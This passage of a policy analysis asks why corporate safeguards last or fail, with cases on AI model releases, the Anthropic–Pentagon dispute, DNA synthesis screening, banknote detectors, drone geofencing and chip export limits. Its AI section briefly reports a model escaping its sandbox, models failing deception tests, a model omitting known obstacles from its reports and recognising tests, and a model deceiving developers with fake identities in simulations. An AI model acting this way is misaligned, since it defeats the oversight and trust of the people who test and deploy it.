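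OpenAI was under political pressure when it made the decision, although no regulator ordered it and Jackson calls it "seemingly unilateral". In June the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, and give access customer by customer, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that one of OpenAI's unreleased models had also recently escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test models. Releasing a model that had failed tests for deception would have been hard to defend in Washington that week.

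Legal pressure is hard to rule out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its duties under laws such as the EU's AI Act, while its older Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond the law. Jain attributed the decision to the model's test results, not to either document, but a lawyer could still have warned that releasing the model would look terrible in a later lawsuit.

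OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, the date of its safety test report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Customers would have received GPT-6.1 between two and a half and seven weeks earlier, depending on which day in October OpenAI had planned to release it.

Whether OpenAI kept to its standard depends on how much better the new model was. According to the company's summary, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Such omissions are a mild form of the deception that had counted against GPT-6.1. The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

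The summary compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, not the shelved one, so outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI fixed. GPT-6 Astra is also a weak baseline. On the day OpenAI shelved its successor, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, including creating fake identities to deceive software developers. OpenAI deserves some credit for stopping a release it could have gone ahead with. But seven weeks is too short to show that it would hold back a model it could not quickly replace.

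### The model Anthropic sold only to some

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, instead of selling it to everyone. The company wanted defenders to repair their software before attackers had the same tool.

Anthropic kept the arrangement for later models. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the analyst firm Futurum Group, explains that the restricted Mythos tier underpins Fable 5.1, a model on general sale, but that Anthropic offers the full cyber capability only through a programme called Project Glasswing. This makes the safeguard much cheaper than it first appears, because Anthropic can sell most of what the model does to almost everyone, and the customers who most want the rest can apply for it.

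OpenAI and Google also limit their most capable cyber versions to approved users. Futurum Group writes that the three companies reached this conclusion independently, which is doubtful, since they can read each other's announcements. A company that restricts access loses fewer customers if its rivals do the same. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to businesses only, a temporary restriction meant to let them repair vulnerabilities before wider access.

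Political pressure does not easily explain Anthropic's original decision, because according to Semafor the capabilities of Mythos drew the regulators' scrutiny. It may well explain why the restriction has lasted. Once the administration had asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6, a developer that put its best hacking tool on general sale would have risked a conflict with the government. From June onwards, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company kept the restriction out of caution or to avoid that conflict.

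### The customer Anthropic refused

The Pentagon pushed Anthropic to remove the safeguard during their dispute over Claude. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic was therefore asking for limits that the law might not impose.

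In February 2026, after the talks failed, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. The government labelled the company a supply chain risk, which let the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop defence contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that Dario Amodei did not back down.

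Anthropic probably stood to lose more business from Pentagon contractors than from the contract itself. A contractor barred from using Claude on Pentagon projects has a reason to choose another model for all its work, if only to avoid running two. OpenAI made a deal for classified networks within hours, so a rival gained more clearly from Anthropic's restraint than any did from DJI's or Nvidia's.

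Anthropic has won one court case and lost another, because the Pentagon relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in California ruled that using one of them had been "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the use of the other by two votes to one. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review. Meanwhile, the ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work.

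Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse national security tasks. A vendor can protect the public by changing what its product refuses, but its power to do so may make customers unwilling to depend on it. Fire crews had a similar complaint about DJI, though much less was at stake.

Hidden government pressure cannot explain why Anthropic kept this limit, since the government was punishing the company for it. The case is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a large customer on principle, but poor evidence about ordinary commercial pressure, in which thousands of customers gradually leave and no single opponent is to blame. The public fight with the Pentagon may also have won Anthropic some admirers among its staff and other customers.

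In the same month, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause development. The same leaders made both decisions, so their convictions alone can't explain why they kept one promise and dropped the other. Anthropic lost one customer and some of that customer's contractors by refusing two military uses, but it could have lost its whole business by pausing while rivals went ahead.

### Companies that screen orders for DNA

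A biologist can order a gene by typing its sequence into a company's website and receive the DNA by post. Someone could use the same service to order part of a dangerous virus. In 2006 the Guardian journalist James Randerson showed how easy this was by having a short fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a home address.

Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a screening protocol. Software compares each ordered gene with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. It also translates the DNA into the protein it would produce, because many DNA sequences can encode the same protein. If the software finds a match, a biologist checks whether the gene is harmful, since dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless relatives. The company also checks who the customer is and may ask what the gene is for. It can refuse the order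 or contact the authorities, and it keeps records for at least eight years.

Competition over cost did not weaken the consortium's screening protocol, though it easily could have. *Keeping genes out of terrorists' hands* (Check Hayden, Nature, 2009) describes how the industry had split over screening. The manufacturers DNA2.0 and Geneart favoured a cheaper automatic check against a fixed list, while others wanted an expert to examine each suspicious match. Both manufacturers then joined the consortium, whose protocol included expert review.

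Screening costs little on most orders because only matches need an expert. As an invented example, if 2% of orders produce a match and each match takes a biologist half an hour at $80 an hour, the average cost is 80 cents an order. That is less than 1% of a $100 order, but 4% if the price of the same DNA falls to $20. DNA has become much cheaper over the years while biologists' time has not, so a company that doesn't screen has a growing cost advantage unless the software produces fewer false matches. It can also ship faster and ask fewer questions.

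The consortium has said that its members hold about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, a figure that is hard for outsiders to check. Even if it is right, someone with bad intentions needs only one company outside the consortium. Most buyers are universities and drug companies, which probably care more about reliable delivery than about avoiding a few questions. This may be why non-members have not taken over the market.

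Screening of DNA orders has lasted, but it has worked less well. For *Evaluating the robustness of current nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2024) ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, with the FBI's knowledge, and 36 of them shipped the DNA. The fragments were legal to sell and the buyers were biosecurity researchers, so this was not quite the same as supplying a terrorist. But it suggests that companies have kept up a form of screening that a skilled buyer can get past. A stricter version would raise more false alarms and cost more, and it might not have survived as long.

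Although this safeguard is voluntary, the law has supported it. American rules restrict who may possess certain pathogens, and exporters need a licence to send some genetic material abroad, so companies already need some way to recognise controlled sequences. The US government also published draft screening guidance within weeks of the consortium's launch, so the founders knew that officials were paying attention to screening.

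The government later came close to requiring screening indirectly. A framework that the White House issued in 2024 was due to require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screened, starting in late April 2025. In early May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. American companies entered 2026 without a general legal duty to screen. Early that year, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would create one. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed screening duties in its Biotech Act in December 2025.

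The American delay accidentally tested whether companies were screening only because they expected a mandate. If so, some should have stopped when the government withdrew its framework, but the consortium's members kept their protocol in the months that followed. They may still have expected a mandate later, and a company that dropped screening just before an outbreak would have faced ruin.

### Copiers and software that recognise money

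In 2002 Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, was experimenting with a colour photocopier that refused to copy banknotes. He worked out that it was detecting a pattern of five small circles that central banks print on their notes. He named the pattern the EURion constellation because it resembled Orion and he had found it on euro notes.

Image software uses a different detector. A group of central banks commissioned it and offered it to manufacturers, who did not have to design anything or decide which notes to protect. Adobe built it into Photoshop CS in 2003, although no law required it to. When a user tries to open a scan of a protected note, the program blocks the file and refers the user to a website about the rules for reproducing money.

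Adobe did not announce the feature, so users discovered it themselves. The company told the Associated Press in January 2004 that it had added the feature at the request of the central banks. Some customers were angry that Adobe had added code it could not explain, and designers complained that they had lawful reasons to use pictures of money. Many countries allow such pictures if, for example, they are much smaller or larger than the real note.

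Adobe kept the block and had little commercial reason to remove it. The detector costs almost nothing per copy sold, and most customers never scan a banknote. Those who do can usually obtain an approved image or use another program, such as the free image editor GIMP, which has no such block. A rival would have been unlikely to win many customers by advertising that its software could copy banknotes.

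Manufacturers were under some hidden pressure here too. The Associated Press reported that the European Union already had a formal proposal to make such detectors compulsory, so manufacturers had reason to think that refusing the central banks' request would lead to a law. But Adobe kept the detector long after that threat had faded, which suggests that the threat helps explain why Adobe adopted it but not why Adobe kept it. The detector had no running cost and drew few complaints, so Adobe had nothing to gain from removing it.

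The block is also easy to avoid, which may have helped it survive. Anyone determined to counterfeit money can use other software, so the block mainly stops casual counterfeiters with a scanner. Central banks seem content with that because they have other defences, such as watermarks and special paper.

### What the lasting cases have in common

The table includes DJI's no-fly zones, which ended, for comparison. If they share a feature with the safeguards that lasted, that feature can't explain why the others lasted.

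| Safeguard | Cost per sale | How often honest customers meet it | Rivals | Who supplies the standard | Time tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | All sales of that model | Every customer waits | A handful | OpenAI | Seven weeks |
| Restricted access to Mythos | Sales to users without approval | Whenever they want its full cyber ability | A handful, at least two with similar limits | Anthropic | About eight months |
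| Anthropic's limits on military use | Nothing on ordinary sales, but one large customer lost | Rarely, outside defence | A handful | Anthropic | About ten months of open dispute |
| DNA screening | Small, but a growing share of the price | Occasionally | Dozens | An industry consortium, with government guidance | 17 years |
| Banknote detection in Photoshop | Close to zero | Rarely | A few large vendors and many small ones | Central banks | 23 years |
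| DJI's no-fly zones (ended) | Staff time for every unlock request | About a million requests a year | Several, mostly without a block | DJI | About 11 years |

The three AI cases are too recent to be much evidence of durability. DJI's block lasted over a decade before the company began to remove it, and a 2022 version of this table would have listed it as a success. The AI cases do show that a company will sometimes accept a loss, but that is easier to establish than durability.

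The number of competitors explains little about which safeguards lasted. DNA companies have many competitors and have kept their screening, while DJI dominated its market and dropped its block. But the two markets differ in too many other ways for these cases to show that competition is harmless to safeguards. "Cost per sale" is also an awkward measure for the AI cases, where the company loses a single contract or delays a single product.

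Outside bodies wrote the standards in the two cases that have lasted longest. That might matter a good deal, because a company that leaves a shared scheme has to explain itself to the other members or to a central bank, whereas DJI could decide alone. However, both safeguards are also cheap, so we can't tell which feature made them last. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also had a shared standard, but its members did not cut pollution faster than other firms.

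Of the four features that might explain how long a safeguard lasts, the most convincing is how often honest customers run into it, because Adobe's Photoshop and DJI's drones are fairly similar cases. Both companies led their markets and built a hard block against something that was already illegal for the user. Both had rivals without such a block, and determined users could get around either one. Adobe's block rarely gets in the way of anyone with a good reason to continue, while DJI's did so more often every year as more professionals took up drones. Two companies are a small sample, but here at least a mechanism explains the difference, and DJI itself complained about these obstructions.

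## Drone laws: what manufacturers built because they had to

American law requires manufacturers to build drones that identify themselves, European law requires drones that warn the pilot, and Chinese law requires electronic fences. DJI sells under all three systems, so its products give some idea of what legal requirements add to the safeguards a company would build voluntarily.

### Remote ID in the United States

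The FAA's Remote ID rule, issued in January 2021, is the main American mandate on how manufacturers design drones. It requires new drones to broadcast their identity, position, height and speed, their operator's location, and the time.

The rule requires a drone to test its broadcast equipment before take-off and to stay on the ground if the equipment has failed. So the FAA was willing to make manufacturers block take-off when a drone can't identify itself, but not when it is next to a runway. The difference makes some sense, because a drone can check its own transmitter but can't check whether its pilot has permission to fly.

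Manufacturers had until 16 September 2022 to comply with the FAA's Remote ID rule. The FAA had accepted a technical standard for the broadcasts only the month before, so it delayed enforcement until December. Pilots had another year. They could comply by flying a drone with built-in Remote ID, attaching a broadcast module to an older one, or flying at an approved site such as a model aircraft club. Modules were scarce and the FAA had approved few sites, so it delayed enforcement against pilots from September 2023 to 16 March 2024, more than three years after it issued the rule.

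For DJI, the rule mostly changed who could receive the signal. Since 2017 its drones had voluntarily broadcast similar information to AeroScope, a receiver that DJI sold to police forces and airports. The rule required a common format that anyone nearby can pick up with a suitable phone, and DJI added it to several existing models with a software update. Manufacturers that had never broadcast such information had to add a new function.

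Pilots' compliance is hard to measure because a Remote ID receiver can't detect a drone that isn't broadcasting. Researchers would have to compare the receiver's log with radar or cameras covering the same area.

Police took longer to benefit from the rule than manufacturers took to comply with it. The broadcast identifies a drone by number, and police need the FAA's records to match that number to an owner. In June 2024, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the police forces it had interviewed knew little about Remote ID or how to use it. A year later, in Executive Order 14305, Trump (2025) gave the FAA 60 days to provide federal, state and local agencies with automated, real-time access to the personal details linked to the signals, which suggests that such access had not been working well.

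This weakens DJI's argument that removing its American block in January 2025 was consistent with the aims of Remote ID. At the time, many police officers could not quickly find out whose drone they were looking at, so the replacement for the block was only partly working.

### American boundaries that drones can ignore

The executive order also gave the FAA 180 days, until 3 December 2025, to publish its temporary flight restrictions and notices to pilots free of charge, in an open format "easily accepted for drone geofencing". The order does not require any manufacturer to use the data.

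Better data makes a voluntary geofence cheaper and more accurate, but it would not reduce the number of unlock requests, which troubled DJI most. The order will probably lead to better warnings, but it gives manufacturers little reason to bring back blocks.

In May 2026 the FAA proposed a process for restricting drone flights over critical sites, which Congress had asked for in 2016 (FAA, 2026). The owner of a refinery, power plant or other critical site could apply for an "unmanned aircraft flight restriction". The applicant would have to show that the site was vulnerable to drones, explain what could happen if someone exploited that vulnerability, and describe how the restriction would fit into its existing security. The FAA would also consider whether the owner had already taken reasonable steps of its own, and would ask for public comments before approving each restriction.

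A restriction would set only a legal boundary. The FAA states that it would not create a physical barrier or authorise the site's owner to set up a geofence. Its main benefit would be to keep law-abiding pilots away, which would help the police to spot those who ignored it. Those pilots could face fines, the loss of their licences or criminal charges.

A hard block would also be a poor fit for the standard version of these restrictions, because pilots working under the FAA's commercial rules could still cross the area if they broadcast Remote ID, notified the site and took the shortest practicable time. Flights under the separate rules for hobbyists are not on the list of those permitted. A surveyor could therefore legally fly over a refinery where someone filming for fun with the same drone could not, and the drone's software could not distinguish between the two.

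The FAA also proposed a stricter version for military bases, intelligence agencies and other highly sensitive sites. A pilot would need permission from both the FAA and the agency responsible for the site. Few people would qualify, so a manufacturer could block flights there without turning away many legitimate users, but the FAA didn't propose that manufacturers do this.

The costs would fall on the sites and the government. The FAA estimates that they would total $21 million to $31 million a year if more than 9,000 sites obtained restrictions, or roughly $2,300 to $3,400 per site. The proposal is not yet law, and the FAA has extended the comment deadline, which was originally 6 July 2026.

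### Why a warning satisfies European law

The EU's product rules for drones, adopted in 2019, require geo-awareness, a function that uses data from member states to detect a potential breach of airspace limits and alert the pilot, who can then prevent it. The rules do not require the drone to stop a pilot who flies on. The drone must be able to load and update the official maps, and it must warn the pilot when its positioning is too poor for the function to work.

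The duty covers three classes of drone, which together range from small consumer models to drones weighing up to 25 kg, but not the class for drones under 250 grams. ASD-STAN's *Aerospace series Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2023), a draft technical standard, gives manufacturers a way to show that their products comply.

European law also allows manufacturers to go further and build in a function that keeps a drone out of certain areas. The function must work smoothly with the flight controls, and the pilot must get clear information when it stops the drone. DJI could therefore have kept its block and added the warning.

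The transition period for the product rules ended on 1 January 2024. Three days later, DJI (2024) announced that it was replacing its own no-fly zones with official maps in several European countries, in line with the regulators' rules. The Swiss aviation office had reminded pilots, in FOCA's *Geofencing DJI* (2023), that the manufacturer's restrictions might differ from the legal ones.

The same law required some manufacturers to do more than they had been doing. In *Flying Parrot drone in restricted zone (airport)*, an undated thread on the developer forum of the French drone maker Parrot, a customer complained that DJI kept locking him out of an area where both the FAA and the control tower had given him permission to fly. Parrot's staff replied that their drones had "absolutely no no-fly zone built-in". To sell such a drone in one of the three European classes, a manufacturer would now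 have to add a warning. That would be a new safeguard for Parrot, though a weaker one than DJI had already built.

The European mandate made DJI's retreat easier to defend, because DJI could point to a legal standard that it still met. Without that standard, it would have had to argue that no safeguard was needed. The mandate probably didn't cause the retreat, since the applications were piling up anyway.

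Britain is a useful check on this explanation. It kept the European definition when it left the EU, but its own product classes began only in January 2026. DJI had removed its British block two years before that, so a British deadline for product design can't explain the timing.

Britain has also continued to set legal limits on where drones can fly. New restricted airspace for drones over Ministry of Defence sites took effect on 19 February 2026, according to *DRONE ONLY*, a notice from the CAA, the country's aviation regulator. Pilots who want to fly there apply through the CAA, and the authority responsible for the site grants any exemption, so public bodies do the kind of reviewing that DJI no longer wanted to do.

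### China's electronic fences

Chinese law comes closest to requiring the hard block that DJI removed elsewhere. China's main drone regulation (State Council and Central Military Commission, 2023) took effect on 1 January 2024. It requires light and small drones, which include most camera drones above 250 grams, to be able to stay within permitted airspace. It defines this as controlling the drone's height and horizontal range through technical measures such as electronic fences.

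A mandatory national standard, GB 42590-2023, followed on 1 June 2024. It sets technical requirements in 17 areas, including electronic fences, remote identification and emergency procedures, according to Xinhua's *China publishes first mandatory national standard for civil drone industry* (2023). "Electronic fence" is more naturally read here as a block, because the regulation refers to controlling where a drone goes, and a warning that the pilot can dismiss doesn't do that. The term by itself could also describe a system that only warns.

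DJI probably still blocks flights in mainland China. Its November 2025 announcement of the switch to warnings covered only "international markets". In October, DoNews (2026), a Chinese technology site, published a machine-written item about unofficial software for getting round DJI's flight limits in China. Such software would have little purpose if DJI's drones only displayed warnings there. Neither piece of evidence is strong, but both fit what the law seems to require.

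If DJI still blocks flights in China, the country offers the closest available comparison between a safeguard that the law requires and one that it doesn't. The same company, selling much the same aircraft, would be stopping pilots where the law requires it and only warning them elsewhere. DJI's argument that the operator should be responsible would then be a preference it acts on only where it has a choice. Autel did something similar some years earlier, when it put no-fly zones in one of its models only for China.

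The invented example of two companies helps explain why a mandate can keep such a block in place. Every manufacturer in China has to pay the running cost, so none can win customers by leaving the fence out. The applications may annoy DJI's Chinese customers as much as its American ones, but the Chinese customers can't legally buy a similar drone without a fence.

The comparison is imperfect, though, because DJI is based in Shenzhen and depends on the Chinese government's goodwill in a way it doesn't depend on Washington's. It might keep blocking flights in China even if the written standard allowed a warning instead.

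Chinese cities also define closed airspace differently from DJI's old system, which left most places open and listed the exceptions. Under the map that Shanghai's city government (2026) published in July, small drones may fly up to 120 metres in marked areas, and all other airspace is controlled. A company can compile its own list of airports and prisons, but only the government can decide which parts of a city are open.

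### Flight reports and drones already sold

Since 1 May 2026 China has also required drones to report their flights to the government. They must send identification data directly to the aviation authority's online platform throughout the flight, and manufacturers may not include any way to switch this off, according to Lexis China's *CAAC Requires Newly Manufactured Drones to Be Equipped with Operational Identification Transmission* (2026). The technical rules are in standard GB 46750-2025, and a companion standard links activating a drone to registration under the owner's real name.

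American Remote ID gives the authorities much less information than the Chinese system does. Its signal reaches only receivers within radio range, so the police must have equipment nearby during the flight. The FAA first proposed that drones also report over the internet but dropped this from the final rule. The Chinese system should make it easier to trace a pilot, but it also gives the state a record of every compliant flight.

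Manufacturers in China must also upgrade drones they sold before the deadline. In the United States, owners had to buy a module if their drone could not broadcast. The Chinese approach makes better use of manufacturers' control over their software, but it works only if the drone has suitable hardware and the owner installs the update.

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
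| Manufacturer's duty near closed airspace | None | Warn the pilot | Fit an electronic fence |
| What DJI's drones do there | Warn | Warn | Probably block |
| Manufacturer's duty on identification | Local radio broadcast | Local radio broadcast in most classes | Continuous reports to a government platform |
| Older drones | Owner adds a module or uses an approved site | Owner may fly most of them only away from people | Manufacturer must upgrade them |

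Beijing has regulated the sale and possession of drones as well as what they can do. In August 2025 the city declared all its territory restricted airspace, where any drone flight needs approval, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Entire Beijing Region Designated as 'No Drone Zone'* (2025). It banned sales from 1 May 2026 but let existing owners keep their drones if they registered them. In September it announced a ban, from 15 November, on possessing or storing drones or their key components within the city limits, according to ABC News' *Beijing bans drone possession in the city after earlier moves* (2026). Owners could sell their drones at buyback points, scrap them for a small subsidy or send them out of the city.

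The new ban came after a small aircraft crashed into a Beijing skyscraper in June, killing the pilot and injuring 13 people. The ban suggests that officials did not trust electronic fences to stop unapproved flights. If no drone in the city could have taken off without approval, a ban on owning one would have added little. But some owners tamper with their drones' software, and a home-built drone may have no fence.

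DJI lost Beijing as a market and responded with a storage service to keep some of its customers there. From 26 October, owners in Beijing could send their drones to the company, which would store and check them, keep the batteries charged and do routine repairs, according to DoNews. The first year was free for owners who had verified their real names, and others paid 199 yuan. DJI would return a drone only to an address in mainland China outside Beijing.

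### The American bar on new foreign drones

In December 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve radio equipment before companies can sell it, added foreign-made drones and critical components to its "Covered List" of security risks. New models on the list cannot get approval (Newsgd, *DJI "disappointed" by U.S. move to block authorizations for foreign-made drones*). Owners can still fly the drones they have, and shops can still sell existing models (Clark, 2025, *The US government's de facto ban on new DJI drones is here*).

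A separate restriction took full effect on 22 December, the same day as the FCC's announcement. It bars buying or using Chinese drones in virtually all federally funded projects, according to UC ANR, the University of California's agriculture and natural resources division.

Unlike the other mandates, the FCC's measure doesn't let a foreign manufacturer comply by changing how its drones work. European law lets a company sell its drones if it adds a warning. The American bar depends on where the company makes the drone, so it would apply to a DJI model even with a perfect geofence.

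The bar therefore gives the government little influence over the design of the many DJI drones that Americans already own. DJI made 83% of the drones that Dedrone's equipment detected in 2025, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (2026). That figure counts detections rather than owners, so it may overstate DJI's share if its customers fly more often, but the company clearly dominates.

Those drones will stay in use for years. If a quarter of those remaining went out of use each year and nobody bought another, 56% would still be flying after two years and 32% after four. The real decline should be slower, because shops can still sell older models. Hu (2026), in a comment for China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, cites the head of an American spray-drone association as saying that some operators are stocking up on them. The newspaper has an interest in showing that the restrictions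 hurt Americans, but buyers often stock up before a product disappears.

Price is another reason for them to keep their old drones. According to an American police drone association that Hu also cites, a DJI drone with a good thermal camera costs less than $10,000, while American ones typically cost $20,000 to $50,000. Switching to an American make such as Skydio would not necessarily bring back a block either.

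To restore the block on DJI drones already in use, the government would need DJI to write an update and owners to install it. The threat of losing the US market would once have given DJI a strong reason to cooperate, but the government has greatly weakened that threat by barring the company's new models regardless of how they work. It still has some leverage because it could also stop sales of existing models, and DJI wants to return. The company challenged the FCC's decision in a federal appeals court on 20 February 2026, according to Fan (2026) of the Global Times. Offering to readmit DJI if it restored the block might therefore work, but it would not address the government's stated objection, which concerns national security rather than airspace.

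The FAA could also require pilots, as it did with Remote ID, to have a working geofence when flying any manufacturer's drone near the most sensitive sites. Owners would then have a reason to install an update, and manufacturers a reason to supply one. Neither the executive order nor the FAA's proposal includes such a requirement.

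## Chip export rules: products designed to a legal limit

DJI could not redesign its products to comply with the American bar on new foreign drones, because the bar depended on where a drone was made. US export rules for AI chips have mostly depended on what a chip can do, so Nvidia could comply by building a weaker one. It did so several times, and each time the government later changed the limit.

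Chip export rules legally restrict what a company may sell to whom. Nvidia may build any chip it likes and sell it freely in the United States, but it needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send its most powerful chips to China. BIS (2023) said the rules aim to restrict China's ability to modernise its armed forces, partly by denying it chips for training AI models that could help to design weapons.

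### How to score a chip

The main measure is total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation (how many binary digits are in each number the chip works with). The strictest category starts at 4,800 in the version of the rule printed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

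Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. It scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is 4% over the limit. Its successor, the H100, scores 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the limit. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, scores 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under half the limit.

Chips work faster with shorter numbers, so multiplying by the bit length prevents a manufacturer from lowering the score by choosing a different precision. The A100 performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and 624 × 8 is again 4,992. If a chip's scores differ at different precisions, the highest one counts. The rule excludes the doubled speeds that Nvidia advertises for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. Including them would raise the A100's score to 9,984.

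### The chips Nvidia made for China

Under the first version of the rule, in October 2022, a chip needed a licence only if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. In November Nvidia began offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its link slowed from 600 to 400 GB/s. In March 2023 it did the same to the H100 and called the result the H800. Both chips kept their full processing scores.

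The link speed mattered because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A slower link should have made training harder, but it did not make it impractical. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained one of its best-known models on 2,048 H800s, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage the traffic between chips. It reported using 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 57 days with all 2,048 chips running.

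BIS had already responded in October 2023 by dropping its test of link speed between chips, as the National Law Review explains, so the A800 and H800 needed licences on their processing scores alone. The bureau said chips under the old limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", in a passage quoted by Export Compliance Daily.

The bureau added a second measure, performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, buyers could have combined many small chips to do the work of a restricted one. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if it scored 2,400 or more with a density of at least 1.6, or scored 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2.

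Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just below both limits. It scored 2,368, under the limit of 2,400, and its area of 814 square millimetres gave it a density of 2.9, under the limit of 3.2. A 400-square-millimetre chip with the same score would have had a density of 5.92, the threshold for the strictest category.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second (16-bit) | Total processing performance | Link speed (GB/s) | Position under the rule at the time |
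|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Reached both 2022 limits |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | Under the 2022 link limit |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Over both 2022 limits |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | Under the 2022 link limit |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | Under the 2023 limits on score and density |

The link speeds are the clearest sign of how closely Nvidia followed the wording of the rules. Nvidia slowed the link when BIS used link speed as a criterion, and gave the H20 the full 900 GB/s after BIS dropped it.

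Gaming cards and others not designed or marketed for data centres were exempt if they scored below 4,800, whatever their density. Nvidia's RTX 4090 scored about 5,285, so in December 2023, ten weeks after the new rule, the company released the RTX 4090 D in China, with 11% fewer processing cores and a score of about 4,708. American drone makers, by comparison, had 20 months to add Remote ID.

### Whether weaker chips served the aim

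The 2023 limits made training much more expensive. To match the raw processing power of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, a developer would need about 13,700 H20s, along with the buildings and electricity to run them. A Chinese company could still buy that many legally, since the rule limited each chip's performance but not the number a customer could have.

The H20 was much better at running a finished model than at training one. To produce each word, a chip has to read most of the model from memory, so memory speed often matters more than processing power. The H20 could read 4,000 GB/s and the H100 3,350, enough to read a 70 GB model about 57 and 48 times per second. BIS had not counted memory speed in its score, so the H20 could beat the H100 at serving a chatbot to one user at a time despite scoring less than a sixth as high.

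Nvidia kept its Chinese business as the limits tightened. Its annual reports show that revenue from customers in China, including Hong Kong, rose from $5.8 billion in the financial year ending January 2023 to $17.1 billion two years later, including sales of gaming cards. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21% to 13% over the same period because sales elsewhere grew faster.

Within months, the mandate changed what Nvidia built, by amounts anyone can check on a data sheet. It was much less successful at keeping useful computing power out of China. The rules bind Nvidia and its American rival AMD equally, so neither can gain by ignoring them, as in the invented example with a fine. But Huawei, which makes its own AI chips in China, is not subject to them. After the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a warning to BIS that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the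 gap.

### The government reverses itself

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would now need an export licence for the H20 because of the chip's memory and link speeds. The H20 was still within the published limits. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell.

Three months later the government reversed its decision and issued licences in late July, but Nvidia had shipped nothing under them by the end of August, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's earnings call. The Trump administration also wanted 15% of the revenue. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said on the same call that the government had published no regulation requiring this (Fortune, 2025).

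A larger reversal followed on 8 December, eight months after the government stopped sales of the H20. President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory and the same total processing performance. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* describes the H200 as six times as powerful as the H20, and its total processing performance is 6.7 times as high.

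In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into a rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. It covers chips that score below 21,000 and have a total memory speed below 6,500 GB/s. Exporters still need a licence for these chips, but officials now consider applications case by case instead of presuming that they will refuse them. BIS had begun to count memory speed, whose omission was the main gap in its 2023 thresholds, but it set the limit high enough for the H200 to pass easily.

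Under the rule, sales to China must not delay orders from American customers, and shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the exporter ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The laboratory can confirm that a chip is as powerful as the exporter claims, but what happens to the chip in China depends mostly on the buyer.

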